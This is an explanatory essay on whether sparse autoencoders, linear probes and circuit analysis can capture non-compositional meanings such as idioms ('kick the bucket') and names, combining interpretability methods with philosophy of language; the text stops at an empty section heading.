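# Can feature-dictionary interpretability handle concepts that are not compositional?

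## Sparse autoencoders, probes and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies what information a neural network's internal states hold and how one state produces the next. Much of this work concerns language models, which are networks that predict text. Suppose a language model is given the sentence "He kicked the bucket". An English speaker knows that the man died, but it isn't obvious where an analyst would find that meaning among the numbers the model computes, or how to recognize it. "Kick the bucket" is non-compositional, which means that readers have to learn its meaning as a whole, and knowing about kicks and buckets doesn't help. Yet the analyst's standard tools break an internal state into simpler pieces. Researchers hope to use these tools to find concepts like deception inside a model, so it matters how well the tools handle meanings that have no such pieces.

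### Inside a transformer

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position, as it travels up the stack, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ in a transformer, the standard design for language models, as

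$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Both parts of the layer add to the stream. So, apart from some rescaling, the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything earlier components have added. This makes it tempting to treat an internal state as a sum and look for its terms.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions in the text and uses them to bring in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons.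 An activation is any internal value or vector the model computes.

In models that generate text, an attention head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. In "He kicked the bucket", the vector at "kicked" therefore depends only on "He kicked", so it is the same whether he died or kicked a ball. The meaning "died" could first appear at "bucket", after some head has brought information about "kicked" there.

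### Features as directions

Neurons mostly don't correspond one-to-one with concepts, though that would be the simplest arrangement to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and many turned instead to directions in the whole space of activations.

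A feature, in this vocabulary, is a property that researchers suppose the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "someone has died". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength. An analyst can estimate the strength by projecting the activation onto the direction, $\phi_i^\top h(x)$. Adding or subtracting a multiple of $\phi_i$ strengthens or weakens the feature. If "died" has such a direction, the projection should be large for "He died" and, at the last token, for "He kicked the bucket".

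The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that all features are linear, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version is very probably false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They object that the weak version can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". They propose making the claim about one named feature at a time, for a specific model, layer and set of inputs. That seems right, and it means that evidence for a linear "French" direction doesn't support the claim that "died" has one too.

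A model presumably needs far more features than its vectors have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $m \gg d$. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular ones. Projecting onto one direction therefore also picks up a little of the others, but this interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are present at once. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a result from signal processing that can help an analyst recover the features. Under suitable conditions, one can recover a long list of quantities from a much shorter list of measurements if most of the quantities are zero.

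Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since many features would have to share each neuron. But Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that methods based on superposition can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. The standard reference for large models is the work of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied SAEs to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes $F$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_F$ from it,

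$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i^\top h + b_i),$$

where the SAE learns $u_i$ and $b_i$ in training, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these numbers and a learned offset $a$:

$$\hat{h} = a + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_F v_F.$$

Each $i$ is one latent, with its own direction $v_i$, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. (Templeton and colleagues call the latents "features". Keeping the two words apart is safer, since a unit that comes out of training may or may not match a property that the model represents.) Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average, over many activations, of

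$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(z_1\|v_1\| + z_2\|v_2\| + \dots + z_F\|v_F\|\bigr).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Ideally, the penalty would count the active latents, but that count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so the penalty uses the total size of the activations instead. It also includes the length of each decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could make every $z_i$ tiny and every direction long, and get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

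The substitute penalty also makes latents weaker than they should be, even when their concept is plainly present. Several later designs avoid this. The simplest, the top-$k$ SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation. Barez and colleagues report that values of $k$ between 32 and 150 are common.

Dictionary size and the number of active latents are separate quantities. Dictionary size determines how many different things could have an entry, while the number of active latents determines how long the description of any one token is. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

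These descriptions are incomplete. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents recur when the same SAE is retrained on the same data from a different random start, though frequent and semantically clear ones are more stable. An analyst who finds no latent for "died" at "bucket" therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept there, because the concept may be in the unexplained variance, or another training run might have produced a latent for it.

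### How latents get their labels

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name a latent, an analyst searches a large body of text for the passages that activate it most and looks for what they share. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each latent they discuss, and the examples for one latent all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers have a language model propose each description from the top passages.

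Checking a label is a separate step from assigning it. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a label fitted the text on which the latent was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). They also changed the latent's value and tested whether the output of the model under study changed to match the label.

The rating starts from passages where the latent is active, so it can't reveal passages where the latent should have been active but wasn't. This matters for idioms because a latent labeled "death" could score 3 on every rated passage and still be zero on "He kicked the bucket". Conversely, if a latent's top passages all contain that idiom, they don't show whether the latent represents death, slang or that particular string of words.

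### Linear probes

A linear probe starts with a concept and looks for a direction in activation space that corresponds to it. The analyst collects sentences, labels each one (someone dies, nobody dies), and records the model's activation $h$ for each. A simple classifier, often logistic regression, then learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w^\top h + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. An SAE, by contrast, is trained without labels. It learns whatever directions help with reconstruction, and people work out afterwards what they mean. A probe can only find concepts someone thought to look for, but it doesn't depend on the SAE's dictionary having an entry for them. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable than SAEs when the concept is known in advance.

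A probe may fail because the analyst chose the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% in one middle layer.

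A probe's success also needs careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a property can be read off an activation from the claim that the model uses that property to produce its output. A probe tests only the first claim. It may also have learned something other than the intended concept, such as words like "funeral" that tend to occur in sentences about death. Testing it on idioms absent from its training data would help rule this out.

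### Circuits, patching and ablation

Finding out what the model uses requires intervening in it. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is said to produce a particular behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the idea with an invented example in which only two components matter for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize".

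Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs and measures the effect on the output. Patching replaces the activation with one from a run on a different prompt, here one made of random words. If the analyst puts activations from the random prompt into the "Nobel Peace" run, replacing either word's embedding, the head's output or the neuron's activation destroys the prediction, so all of them are necessary. If the analyst instead puts single activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into the random one, only the neuron brings "Prize" back. Restoring the head's output alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. An analyst who ran only the second experiment would find the neuron but miss the head and embeddings that the prediction also depends on.

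Patching also lets the analyst choose what varies. Ablating the state at "bucket" would damage the grammar, the tense and the literal word along with the idiom. Patching in the state from "He kicked the pail" removes mainly the idiom and leaves most of the rest intact.

Real circuits are messier than the invented one. When a researcher disables one component, others sometimes compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they restored about 70% of the lost effect. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

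The nodes of a circuit can also be latents. In one such method, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the MLP outputs from sparse latents. They then trace how latents influence one another on a single prompt. The resulting graphs are much easier to read than graphs of heads and layers, but they describe the replacement model, which can behave differently from the original. In a test on an 18-layer model, the two had the same most likely next token on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make them match exactly on a given prompt by adding correction terms, but those terms are unexplained.

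### The methods in 2026

The large laboratories now put less emphasis on reverse-engineering whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

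SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 still called them a valuable tool and presented a new variant. But their main justification is now disputed. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence, and that ordinary improvements in architecture make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language models, reporting that their MLP neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. If they are right, there is less need to train a separate dictionary, but the analyst would still have to find out which neurons, if any, represent "died".

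Other recent tools do without a dictionary of latents. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic improved in its *Circuits Updates* of October 2026, applies a single linear map at each layer and reads out the concepts that the model represents there as tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The description could contain the word "died" even if no latent stood for it. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly require the description to be true.

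## What makes a meaning non-compositional

"Kick the bucket" is non-compositional in English, but an analyst can't infer from this how a model's activations will represent it. A model might represent an idiom very simply and an ordinary phrase in a complicated way. Separating claims about the language from claims about the model requires a more exact definition of non-compositionality, which comes from the philosophy of language.

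### The principle of compositionality

According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends on its structure and the meanings of its parts, and on nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) includes a mathematical version due to the logician Richard Montague. Write $m(e)$ for the meaning of an expression $e$, and let $F$ be a rule of grammar that joins the expressions $e_1, \dots, e_k$ into a longer one. A language is compositional if every such $F$ has a matching operation $G$ on meanings, with

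$$m(F(e_1, \dots, e_k)) = G(m(e_1), \dots, m(e_k)).$$

For example, $F$ might join "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" into a sentence. $G$ then takes the man Caesar and the set of people who conquered Gaul, and returns the meaning of the sentence.

Since $G$ works on meanings alone, replacing a word with a synonym can't change the meaning of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* uses this as a test. "Pail" means the same as "bucket", but "He kicked the pail" doesn't mean that he died, so "kicked the bucket" fails the test. A defender of the principle can reply that the idiom is one long word containing spaces, but that reply is circular unless there is some reason, apart from the meaning, to treat it as a single word.

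The equation puts very few limits on $G$, which needn't be addition or anything simple. In a language without synonyms, even a random assignment of meanings to sentences would satisfy the equation, because no two sentences would give $G$ the same inputs. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, quotes a similar point from the linguist Barbara Partee: if the syntax is loose enough and the meanings are rich enough, a linguist can surely describe any natural language compositionally. The principle therefore constrains a language only when combined with some independent view of what the structures and meanings are.

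Even the usual wording of the principle of compositionality leaves it unclear whether the same grammatical construction must always combine meanings in the same way. If it must, Szabó explains, phrases like "red apple" and "pink grapefruit" are a problem, because we call an apple red for its skin but a grapefruit pink for its flesh. If it needn't, the principle permits almost anything, including a rule that depends on a coin toss.

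The building principle is the claim that the meaning of the whole literally contains the meanings of the parts. It is much stronger than compositionality and doesn't follow from it. But anyone who expects a model's representation of "blue square" to consist of a "blue" piece and a "square" piece is relying on something like the building principle.

### Why people believe the principle

Most readers will not have seen the sentence "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television" before, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they understand it immediately. According to the argument from productivity, they can do this because they know the words and the grammar, and these determine the sentence's meaning. A related argument, from systematicity, starts from the fact that people who understand "dogs chase cars" and "cats eat mice" also understand "dogs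 eat mice".

Szabó considers the case for compositionality surprisingly weak. Productivity shows that listeners can work out new meanings from something, but that something could include predictable features of the context. In chess notation, for example, "Nb5" means that a knight moves to b5, but doesn't specify which knight or where it started. Readers who have followed the game from the beginning can work that out, so they can understand games they have never seen even though the symbols in the line don't determine the move. According to Szabó, the argument supports only the cautious claim that compositionality holds "by and large".

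Idioms are compatible with that weaker claim. People learn them one at a time, so they aren't among the new expressions the argument is about. This is true even if there are many idioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate of around 25,000 in English.

Language models complicate the argument from productivity because they also handle sentences that were not in their training data. If they do this without composing meanings, then humans' ability to do it is weaker evidence that humans compose meanings. So what analysts find inside these models also bears on the philosophical question.

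### Kinds of exception

Idioms differ in how much their words contribute. Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, separate idiomatic phrases such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning can't be divided among the words, from idiomatically combining expressions such as "pull strings", whose meaning can. "Spill the beans" belongs with "pull strings": "spill" stands for "divulge" and "the beans" for "the secret". Speakers can't predict these meanings from the literal ones and have to learn them, but once learned, the meanings combine in the ordinary way.

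The difference affects grammar, as Corver, Van Craenenbroeck and colleagues (2019) illustrate in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on verbal idioms. "The beans were spilled" and "Bob spilled the juiciest beans first" both keep the figurative meaning, and a speaker can also say "spill the gossip". But "kick the bucket" loses its figurative meaning in the passive, so "the bucket was kicked" can only describe a literal bucket.

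Some idioms don't fall clearly on either side, because whether the meaning divides depends partly on the paraphrase. "Hit the road" divides into parts if it means "start on a journey", but not if it means "leave". Corver and colleagues also describe a study of English and German texts by Christiane Fellbaum, who found that all kinds of verbal idiom undergo grammatical changes in everyday use. Laporte (2018), in *Choosing features for classifying multiword expressions*, objects that judgements about whether an idiom's parts carry meaning are graded and unreliable, and mentions a researcher who gave up trying to make them for 5,000 Dutch expressions. It seems best to treat "kick the bucket" and "spill the beans" as points on a scale.

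In a model that reads from left to right, both parts of the figurative meaning of "spill the beans" may first appear at "beans", even though a linguist would assign one part to "spill" and the other to "beans". Similarly, the meaning "died" may first appear at "bucket" in "kicked the bucket".

Proper names are another kind of exception. "Einstein" has no meaningful parts, so people have to learn whom it refers to, much as they have to learn the word "dog". A longer name can contain familiar words, but knowing what "tiger" and "woods" mean doesn't tell anyone who Tiger Woods is.

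Names are also a problem for the principle in sentences about what someone expects or believes. If a name simply means its bearer, then "Lady Gaga" and "Stefani Germanotta" are synonyms, and the principle implies that "Elaine expects to see Lady Gaga" means the same as "Elaine expects to see Stefani Germanotta". But if Elaine has never heard the singer's legal name, the first sentence seems true and the second false. So either names mean more than their bearers, or the principle fails here, or it is wrong to judge that one sentence is true and the other false.

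Tokenization creates a kind of exception for language models that has no counterpart in English grammar. Tokens needn't coincide with morphemes, the smallest meaningful units of a language, such as "cat" and the plural "-s". A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) might split "Einstein" into "Ein" and "stein", even though a stein is a beer mug and has nothing to do with the physicist. This doesn't violate the principle of compositionality, because "stein" isn't a constituent of the name. But the model still has to learn what the sequence means as a whole, just as an English speaker has to learn "kick the bucket".

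Sometimes the words and grammar of a phrase don't fully determine its meaning, and listeners have to work it out from context. At a children's party, "the dog spoon" could be the spoon with a picture of a dog on it or the one the dogs have been licking. The phrase isn't an idiom, because no one has to learn it in advance.

### The pet fish problem

A pet fish is anything that is both a pet and a fish, but people's judgments of how typical something is don't combine so simply. In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a very typical pet fish, but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. *Typicality and Compositionality*, by Hampton and Jönsson, reviews the decades of research that followed.

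Suppose (with invented numbers) that a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish. In fuzzy logic, membership of a category comes in degrees, and one standard rule for combining such scores takes the lower one, here 0.3. Under the standard rules, a combination can't score higher than either of its parts, but a guppy's score as a pet fish should be close to 1.

A cleverer rule won't help, as Osherson and Smith showed with a figure halfway between a circle and a square. Write $t_A(x)$ for how typical the figure $x$ is of category $A$. The figure is equally good as a circle and as a square, so $t_{\text{circle}}(x) = t_{\text{square}}(x)$. For any function $f$ whatsoever, it follows that

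$$f(t_{\text{round}}(x), t_{\text{circle}}(x)) = f(t_{\text{round}}(x), t_{\text{square}}(x)).$$

But the figure is a much better round square than round circle. So how typical something is of a combined concept isn't a function of how typical it is of the parts.

One explanation is that people represent a category by a prototype, a collection of properties that its members tend to have. To understand "pet fish", they merge two prototypes and drop properties that don't fit, such as being good to stroke. This predicts some illogical judgements. Suppose that belonging to category A requires any two of three properties, belonging to B requires any two of another three, and belonging to both requires any four of the six. Something with three A properties and one B property then counts as "both A and B" without counting as B. People make this kind of error in experiments, with combinations such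 as "sports that are also games". The errors are regular, though. Hampton and Jönsson report that ratings for the two categories predicted 90–95% of the variance in ratings for the combination, provided the formula let the effect of one rating depend on the other.

Fodor and Lepore (1996) draw a stronger conclusion in *The red Herring and the pet fish*. They argue that concepts must be compositional, since people can form endlessly many new ones, and that prototypes aren't compositional, so concepts can't be prototypes. They call this "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets". Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, reply that a prototype may be only one part of a concept. Each concept could also have a core that determines what it applies to, and then only the cores would need to combine.

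The reply seems right, though limited, and it implies that whether a phrase is compositional depends on which kind of meaning is at issue. The meanings of "pet" and "fish" determine which things count as pet fish, but not what a typical pet fish is like. A language model has presumably learned both, because texts about pet fish mention tanks and bowls. If an analyst finds "aquarium" represented at the word "fish", that alone doesn't show that the model has learned the phrase as an idiom.

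### Expression, concept, vector and computation

Compositionality is a property of expressions in a language. An analyst also needs to ask whether the concept has parts, whether the model's vector for it is a sum of vectors for the parts, and whether the model computes that vector in separable steps. The answers can differ for the same phrase, though people often treat these as one question.

"Kick the bucket" is a non-compositional expression for a fairly simple concept, dying. Conversely, "bachelor" is a single word, but the concept arguably has parts, such as being unmarried and being a man. Some philosophers, including Fodor, deny that the concepts behind single words have any parts. "Blue square" is a compositional expression, and its concept plausibly has two parts that match the words. "Einstein" is harder to classify. If the name just means the man, then being a physicist isn't part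 of its meaning, though it is surely part of what most people think of when they hear it.

The question about vectors can be put in a formula. Let $h(c, s)$ be a model's vector at the end of a phrase with colour $c$ and shape $s$, and write

$$h(c, s) = a + u_c + w_s + r(c, s),$$

where $a$ is a constant vector, $u_c$ depends only on the colour and $w_s$ only on the shape. If these are chosen to fit as well as possible, the remainder $r(c, s)$ is the interaction term. When it is zero for all phrases, changing "red" to "blue" shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the shape:

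$$h(\text{blue}, \text{square}) - h(\text{red}, \text{square}) = h(\text{blue}, \text{circle}) - h(\text{red}, \text{circle}).$$

An analyst could test the idiom the same way, by comparing how the phrase's vector changes when "pail" is replaced with "bucket" after "kicked the" and after "dropped the". If each phrase's vector is a sum of its words' vectors, the two changes will be equal. If they differ, the difference may include the meaning "died", but its size alone won't show what it includes.

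An expression can be compositional even if its representation includes an interaction term. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" are both compositional, but a plain sum of word vectors would be the same for both, so a model can't distinguish them using that sum alone. An idiom can also be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, which requires a sum of features but doesn't require those features to correspond to words. The vector for "kicked the bucket" could be exactly the sum of "died", "past tense" and "informal". Similarly, the vector for "Einstein" could be a sum of "physicist", "German-born" and many other features without being a sum of features of "Ein" and "stein".

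The residual stream is always a sum of the outputs of earlier components, but this also doesn't settle whether a meaning is compositional, because one of those outputs may depend on both words. In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, for instance, a single neuron responded only when the two words occurred together.

That circuit still splits into steps that an analyst can describe and alter separately. The model could handle "kick the bucket" in the same way. An attention head would copy information about "kicked" to the position of "bucket", and a neuron that detects the combination would then add the meaning "died". The computation would be fairly easy to explain even though the idiom's meaning doesn't follow from its words. For "Einstein", some components might recognize the name from its tokens, and later ones might add facts about the man.

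Conversely, a vector can be a sum of parts even when the computation that produced it doesn't divide into those parts. A model that represents only two colours and two shapes could have one neuron for each of the four combinations. The "blue square" neuron adds $u_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{square}}$ to the stream, and the other three do the same for their combinations. Every vector is then exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. But no component handles blue in general, and ablating the "blue square" neuron would remove both the colour and the shape from blue squares while leaving blue circles intact.

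## What each method assumes about parts

SAEs, linear probes and circuit analysis all explain a model's internal states by splitting something into pieces. This suggests an argument that they must fail on idioms, names and anything else that people have to learn as a whole:

1. The method treats an activation as a sum of features.
2. If an activation is a sum of features, then the activation for a phrase is a sum of contributions from its words.
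3. The meaning of a non-compositional phrase isn't a sum of its words' meanings.
4. So the method can't represent that meaning.

In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) come close to defending this argument. They name "kick the bucket" and "Starbucks" as expressions with properties that don't reduce to their parts, and write that the linear reconstruction in a standard SAE "cannot, in principle, represent nonlinear composition". On their account, a standard SAE must either give "Starbucks" its own latent or activate a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent. But the same two latents would be active in any text where a star and coffee happen to occur together.

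But a dictionary can represent "Starbucks" by giving the name its own latent. Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large enough dictionary could hold entries for word parts, words and phrases, and that this would work well for reconstruction and intervention. They object that an analyst couldn't then see how the model builds "Starbucks" out of simpler parts. That is a much weaker claim than the conclusion above, and intuitive examples like this one give it little support, because "coffee" isn't part of the word "Starbucks" and nobody could work out what the company sells from "star" and "bucks".

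The argument fails at the second premise because the features in the sum needn't correspond to words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah defines a linear representation without reference to words, as one in which features combine by addition and a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer.

### Which premises each method needs

An SAE assumes that an activation is a sum, because its decoder can only output sums. But training doesn't give the SAE word boundaries, so the terms of the sum don't have to match words.

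A linear probe requires only that some flat boundary separates the activations where the concept is present from those where it is absent. The rest of the activation could be in any format.

In circuit analysis, the parts are components or steps in a computation. An analyst who traces the circuit for an idiom doesn't have to assume that the vectors add up in any particular way. The nearest equivalent of the first premise is that the components' separate effects on the output add up to their joint effect, which researchers can test directly.

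Also, even when a phrase's meaning is not compositional, its vector may be close to a sum of word vectors. In an early layer, the vector at "bucket" may contain little more than the words "kick" and "bucket", because the model hasn't yet computed the meaning "died". An SAE could reconstruct that vector accurately, but an analyst wouldn't find "died" in it because that meaning isn't there yet.

### An idiom in three dimensions

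Suppose a model's activations have only three dimensions, with

$$\text{kick} = (1,0,0), \quad \text{bucket} = (0,1,0), \quad \text{die} = (0,0,1),$$

and suppose the vector at the end of "kick the bucket" is $(0.2, 0.3, 0.8)$. Adding the two word vectors gives $(1,1,0)$, which is a poor prediction: it has too much of both words and nothing of "die". Scaling the words first helps a little. The closest the analyst can get is $0.2\,\text{kick} + 0.3\,\text{bucket} = (0.2, 0.3, 0)$, which leaves

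$$(0.2, 0.3, 0.8) - (0.2, 0.3, 0) = (0, 0, 0.8).$$

This remainder is the phrase's interaction term, and here it is simply 0.8 times "die".

An SAE whose dictionary has one latent for each of the three directions reconstructs the idiom's activation exactly, as $0.2\,\text{kick} + 0.3\,\text{bucket} + 0.8\,\text{die}$. The activation is a sum of features even though the phrase isn't a sum of its words. So the premises about sums and idioms can both be true while the conclusion is false.

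If the dictionary had no "die" latent, the SAE would miss 0.64 of the idiom vector's squared length of 0.77, or about 83%. It would also miss 100% of the vector for the plain verb "die", so the failure comes from the missing latent rather than from the phrase being an idiom.

A probe that takes the third coordinate and subtracts 0.5 also works here. It gives 0.5 for "die", 0.3 for the idiom and −0.5 for each of the literal words, so it correctly groups the idiom with "die". An analyst can also intervene by subtracting 0.8 times the "die" vector from the idiom's vector, which leaves only small components of the two literal words.

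These numbers are invented and show only that the argument is invalid. A real model might give the idiom a direction mostly unrelated to the one for "die", but an SAE could still learn a latent for the idiom.

### Putting interactions into the decoder

Koromilas and colleagues built an SAE that can produce interaction terms itself. Their PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds terms for pairs and triples of latents to the decoder. Leaving out the triples, and writing $\lambda$ for a learned weight, the reconstruction is

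$$\hat{h} = a + \sum_i z_i v_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j v_{ij}.$$

The vector $v_{ij}$ contributes only when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. In the three-dimensional example, PolySAE could reconstruct the idiom without a "die" latent if "kick" and "bucket" jointly contributed $(0,0,0.8)$. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn separately, so the pairs share a small number of directions.

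The PolySAE paper compares PolySAE with standard SAEs on four language models of up to about 2 billion parameters, using three SAE designs for each. When a text classifier could use only one latent, PolySAE's latents raised its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by about 8% on average. But reconstruction didn't improve, with slightly higher error in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower error in three. If linear decoders were leaving out a lot of meaning that only interactions could supply, we would expect the extra terms to reduce the error. However, the error is averaged over ordinary text, where idioms are rare, so it could hide an improvement on them.

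The learned interactions seem to reflect more than which latents occur together. Their strength had almost no correlation with co-occurrence (0.06), and some are easy to interpret, such as the one between "coffee" and "star" in texts about Starbucks. A language model rated 70,000 of the pairs and scored about 12% as highly interpretable.

Koromilas and colleagues also used pairs of latents to steer GPT-2. Adding the directions for "canada" and "oil", for instance, made it name the Keystone pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than a standard SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. However, they added only the plain sum $v_i + v_j$ to the activation, without the pair's interaction term. So the experiment is evidence that PolySAE learns better directions, but it doesn't show that the interaction terms are needed.

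### When no line will do

In the three-dimensional example, the model had already put "die" into the vector, but in the exclusive-or example, it had not computed what the analyst was looking for.

Let $x$ and $y$ each be 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or is true when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe computes $w_1 x + w_2 y + b$, which would have to be positive at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and negative at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Adding the two positive scores gives

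$$w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0,$$

while adding the two negative scores gives

$$w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0.$$

They can't both hold, so no such probe exists. But if the model computes a third coordinate, $p = xy$, then $x + y - 2p$ is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a probe can separate the cases. A single neuron can compute $p$, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ equals $xy$ on these four inputs.

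Idioms can produce the same pattern. "Kicked the bucket" and "bit the dust" both mean "died", while "kicked the dust" and "bit the bucket" are literal. If each phrase's vector were the sum of its words' vectors, any linear score would be a verb score plus a noun score plus a constant. The two idioms contain the same verbs and nouns as the two literal phrases, so both pairs would have the same total score. A linear probe therefore couldn't give both idioms positive scores and both literal phrases negative ones. A probe that separates them must be using an interaction term.

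A single idiom is a much weaker test. A probe that adds the "kick" and "bucket" coordinates and subtracts 1.5 is positive for $(1,1,0)$ and negative for either word without the other. It detects "kick the bucket" even though the vector contains nothing about dying. Researchers who train a probe on one idiom could easily mistake its success for evidence that the model represents the idiom's meaning.

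### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a similar case with coloured shapes, which he borrows from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural codes. A code could have a separate neuron for every coloured shape. A later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to white circles or black triangles, by adding the outputs of those two neurons. If the code instead has neurons for colours and neurons for shapes, a linear function can't make that selection, for the same reason that it can't pick out the two idioms.

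In the code Olah calls compositional, colours and shapes are separate, so a green square is represented by activating "green" and "square" together. He distinguishes this from superposition. Both spread an object's representation over several neurons, and people often call both "distributed", but using more of one leaves less space for the other. With $m$ on/off neurons, a network can store about $m$ features that combine freely. It can store exponentially many items if they never occur together, since each can have its own pattern of neurons, though reading them out requires a nonlinear step. For example, four neurons have 16 patterns, which can represent 16 coloured shapes, but only four features that can be on or off in any combination. Networks can mix the two strategies when only a few features are active at once.

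He thinks decomposition is necessary for understanding because combinations of features multiply so quickly. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations. An analyst can't study a million cases one by one but can study twenty features and how they combine.

Idioms weaken this argument only slightly. Each one adds an entry to the list of things to study, so English idioms would add an estimated 25,000. They also combine normally with the rest of the sentence. For example, "kick the bucket" still takes a subject and a tense in "she will kick the bucket." Exceptions would seriously weaken the argument only if their number grew as fast as the number of combinations.

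An SAE may well miss a rare name or idiom because its dictionary is too small. In the July 2024 update, Olah noted that a dictionary of 13 million latents had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model also had information about small coffee shops in the city. He estimated from this that there were at least a hundred times more features to find.

A probe can detect a part even if the model doesn't use that part to represent the whole. In Olah's example, when a network has one neuron per coloured shape, a probe can detect "red" by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes, but he doesn't think such a network should count as having a "red" feature.

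### What different SAE designs can isolate

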